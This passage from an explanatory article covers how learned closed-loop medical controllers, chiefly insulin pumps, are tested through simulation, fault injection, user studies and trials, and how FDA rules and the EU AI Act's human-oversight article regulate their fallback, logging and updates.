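**Hardware-in-the-loop testing** connects the real device to a simulated patient and runs in real time. Engineers can use it to check whether a network compressed for a pump's small processor still gives the same doses as it did in the laboratory, and whether it finishes its calculation on time while the radio and alarms are running. The equipment that links the pump to the simulation can add delays, so FDA recommends measuring and allowing for them. Five extra seconds make no difference to insulin control, but in a blood-pressure system with a total delay of 10 seconds, they would make the delay 50% longer.

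Testers check the fallback by **injecting faults**. They disconnect the sensor, add noise to its signal, block the tubing or cut the link to the pump, and then check what the device delivers. For a learned controller, the faults should also include bad decisions from a network that is running normally. Testers could replace its output with the maximum permitted dose for an hour, or raise every dose by 30% all night. The 30% increase is probably harder to detect, because no single command looks wrong.

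These tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of. Faults can also combine, and there are often too many combinations to test them all. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testers have to choose the most likely and most dangerous combinations, such as a sensor that fails while the phone that should sound the alarm is out of range.

Some manufacturers also test on animals, whose circulation reacts to drugs in ways that a simulator may miss. FDA recommends animal studies for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies can't answer, and supports alternatives where feasible. An animal study can test the pump, the sensor and the fallback, but it is weaker evidence about a network trained on human data, because the network may behave differently with an animal's readings.

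### Tests with users and patients

When a fallback mode needs a person to act, FDA recommends that the manufacturer verify that users can respond and carry out the expected tasks. Test participants should get the same training as real users. FDA also warns that simulated use may not predict the mistakes people make with automation, so some testing may have to happen during actual treatment. A session of a few hours can't recreate the complacency that develops over months of reliable operation. In the test case, a volunteer who suspects a trick will check a finger-prick meter sooner than someone watching television at home.

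The number of participants is often small as well. When Insulet, which makes Omnipod 5, applied to extend the system's controller to adults with type 2 diabetes, its final usability study had 16 participants, according to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics. If all 16 had handled a takeover correctly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 17%. A study this small can't establish that takeover is reliable, though it can reveal problems such as a confusing screen.

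Before a network doses anyone, a hospital can run it silently alongside the existing treatment and compare its commands with the doses patients receive. FDA's device centre includes this "shadow deployment" among its ideas for evaluating generative AI devices, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For a dosing network, shadow deployment can expose strange commands without putting patients at risk. But the patients' readings reflect the existing treatment, so the test can't show what happens when the network responds to the effects of its own doses.

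A good clinical trial deliberately includes some difficult situations. Insulet enrolled 343 adults for 13 weeks of automated insulin treatment. Participants skipped the insulin dose for a large meal on two days, and exercised on three days without changing their glucose target. Average time in range rose from 45% to 66%, although the trial had no control group. The meals and exercise tested the controller's response to disturbances, but not fallback. FDA recommends that clinical studies also record faults and entries into fallback modes, so that researchers can examine how users respond.

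The trial produced roughly 75 person-years of automated treatment. If a fallback failed dangerously once in every 200 person-years, there would be about a 69% chance that no failure occurred in a trial of that size. Among 50,000 users, the same fault would cause about 250 dangerous failures a year.

**Monitoring in use** is therefore the only stage likely to measure rare failures. It can also show whether a new version of the model leads to more overrides, or whether the controller works less well for people unlike those in its training data. But the manufacturer doesn't know the patient's true glucose. In the test case, the log would show a steady 160 all night, which looks mildly high but uneventful. Unless someone enters a finger-prick result or reports an injury, the manufacturer may never learn of the failure.

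### What FDA recommends, and what the law requires

| Rule or document | Position in October 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US rule for interoperable insulin controllers | In force | Yes |
| FDA guidance on closed-loop devices | Final since September 2023 | No |
| IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for closed-loop controllers | FDA recommends it or an equivalent method | No |
| FDA guidance on pre-approved updates to AI devices | Final, latest version August 2025 | No |
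| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft since January 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed for medical devices to August 2028 | Yes, from that date |

FDA's closed-loop guidance is the most detailed official text on fallback and handoff. A manufacturer may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The guidance refers throughout to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers.

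| Subject | FDA's recommendation | Clause of IEC 60601-1-10 cited |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Detect unsafe conditions and respond safely, without hindering a user who takes over | 8.2.2.3 |
| Entrance criteria | Make sure the controller knows enough about the patient before it starts | None |
| Exit criteria | Tell the user the state of the patient and the device when automatic control ends | None |
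| Logging | Record mode switches, adjustments, user inputs and clinicians' interventions | 6.3 |
| Disturbances | Identify what could upset control, and show that the device copes | 8.2.3.2 |
| Response | State and test how quickly and accurately the device reaches its target | 8.2.2.6 |

FDA's definition of a fallback mode fits learned controllers badly. Following the standard, FDA defines it as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. If a network gives a dangerous dose while every part works, that may not count as a fault. In its design advice, FDA uses broader wording, telling manufacturers to detect unsafe conditions, and the maker of a learned controller would do better to follow that.

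In a short passage on machine learning in the guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model's architecture and training, how they collected the data and divided it between training and testing, and how well the data represent the intended patients. But FDA says it does not intend the guidance to give specific recommendations on machine learning. It directs developers to its Q-Submission process, in which a company asks for feedback before applying to sell a device. This was reasonable in 2023, when few such controllers existed, but these discussions are normally private, so other developers and the public learn little from them.

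FDA says that parts of the guidance may apply to implants such as brain stimulators and pacemakers, but that long-term use of these devices can raise further issues that the guidance doesn't cover.

**Insulin controllers have binding rules of their own.** In December 2019, FDA placed "interoperable automated glycemic controllers" in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and later added them to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. Makers usually reach the market through a 510(k) application, which has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They must also meet a list of special controls, which Innolitics reproduces in full. Among other things, the manufacturer must:

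- provide clinical data from realistic use and a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely
- show that treatment stays safe when communication fails and when it returns
- show that the device handles and logs critical events, such as a blocked tube, that happen while the link is down
- train users and healthcare providers
- collect data after release if FDA decides that this is necessary.

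FDA still applies the rule. In February 2026, the agency used it to clear a Medtronic algorithm that predicts low glucose, as a letter reproduced by Innolitics shows.

The special controls don't mention machine learning, so a neural network controller must meet the same requirements as a PID controller. They require the device to record at least commands and their confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and users' acknowledgements of them, and changes in connection. They don't require it to record user overrides or mode switches, although the non-binding guidance recommends logging both. Requiring both would add little burden for manufacturers and would make failed handoffs much easier to investigate.

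A voluntary standard can become binding if the law adopts it. Since 2 February 2026, US quality-system rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management. FDA hasn't incorporated IEC 60601-1-10 into its rules.

The route to regulatory approval is less clear for other treatments. Felippe and colleagues say that most countries have not fully defined it for closed-loop vasopressor systems, and that the burden of design, safety and regulation has historically outweighed the commercial incentive to build them.

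### Updating a learned controller

A manufacturer that retrains its network would normally have to consider whether the change needs a new application, but US law lets FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan sets out which changes the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

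FDA first finalised its advice on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, with a new section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory professionals. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An invented plan for an insulin network might read:

1. The manufacturer may retrain the network on new patient data, but may not change its inputs, its dose limits or the age range of its users.
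2. Each new version must go through the full set of virtual patients and injected faults.
3. No group of users may lose more than 2 percentage points of time in range in these tests.
4. The new version must pass every fallback test that the old one passed.
5. If overrides or severe lows increase after release, all users return to the old version.

The fourth condition matters even if the fallback code hasn't changed, because the network determines the patient's condition when the fallback begins. Suppose the old version typically left 1 unit of insulin still active at 2 a.m. and the new one leaves 2. If the sensor then fails, the pump switches to the same background rate as before, but the extra unit will lower the patient's glucose by a further 50 mg/dL. Manufacturers should therefore repeat the fallback tests for every version of the model.

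Such a plan suits a network that the manufacturer updates for everyone at once. It is harder to write for a network that keeps learning separately in each pump, because nobody can test every user's version before it delivers a dose. The plan would have to limit how far each version may change and have the pump check that its version stays within those limits.

FDA's broader guidance is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), issued in January 2025 and marked as not for implementation, covers applications to sell AI-enabled devices and how manufacturers should manage the devices afterwards. Completing it was on FDA's lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

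In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for comments. Mondaq reports that the paper rates risk partly by how far a device moves from giving information to acting autonomously, and partly by how much harm a wrong output could do. A neural network that doses insulin while a person sleeps would rank high on both. However, the paper isn't guidance, and the controllers described here aren't generative.

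### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this advice law. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI controller is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess it. That would include a learned insulin controller. A PID controller with entirely hand-written rules probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, even if it delivers the same doses.

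These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products that already have their own EU safety laws, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment. Medical device manufacturers already have to comply with the EU's medical device regulation.

The requirement for a safe state is more useful than a requirement for a stop button alone, because it rules out a ventilator button that stops the breaths along with the automation.

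### When a safeguard fails in use

In August 2025, Tandem announced a correction for some t:slim X2 insulin pumps because a speaker fault could trigger an error that stopped insulin delivery. It is dangerous for a pump to lose its audible alarms, but also to stop treatment for hours. A better fallback might keep the background insulin running and warn the user by vibration and through their phone. Learning played no part in this hardware fault, but learned controllers depend on the same speakers, batteries and radios.

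In Insulet's trial in type 2 diabetes, a participant requested more insulin than their food needed, according to the FDA summary on Innolitics. The algorithm stopped delivery an hour later as glucose fell, but this was too late to prevent severe hypoglycaemia, which the participant had to correct with carbohydrate. The investigators attributed the event to the manual dose, not to the algorithm. A test programme that simulated only machine faults would have missed this case, so testers should also include mistaken overrides.

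### What studies should report

Researchers can't compare fallbacks if published studies leave out the failures. Felippe and colleagues propose a 12-item checklist for studies of closed-loop vasopressor systems. Several of the items concern override and fallback:

- the criteria for overriding the system, what its fallback mode does, and what triggers manual control
- how often people overrode the system, and why
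- each type of failure, with how often it happened, how long it lasted, how someone detected it and how long recovery took
- rescue treatments and complications that automation may have caused
- the software version and settings.

Under the checklist proposed in the review, studies would also report how quickly staff responded to alarms. No regulator requires the checklist, but most of it would work equally well for insulin, ventilation or anaesthesia. Studies of learned controllers should also report whether the model changed during the study and how often a safety layer altered its commands.

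The reasons for overrides matter as much as their number. Suppose two studies each record 20 overrides in 1,000 hours. In the first, 18 of the 20 were pauses to replace a sensor, while in the second, staff intervened 18 times because a dose looked wrong. Only the second study gives reason to doubt the controller. But if independent reviewers judged 15 of those 18 doses appropriate, the staff would have needed better information about what the controller was doing.
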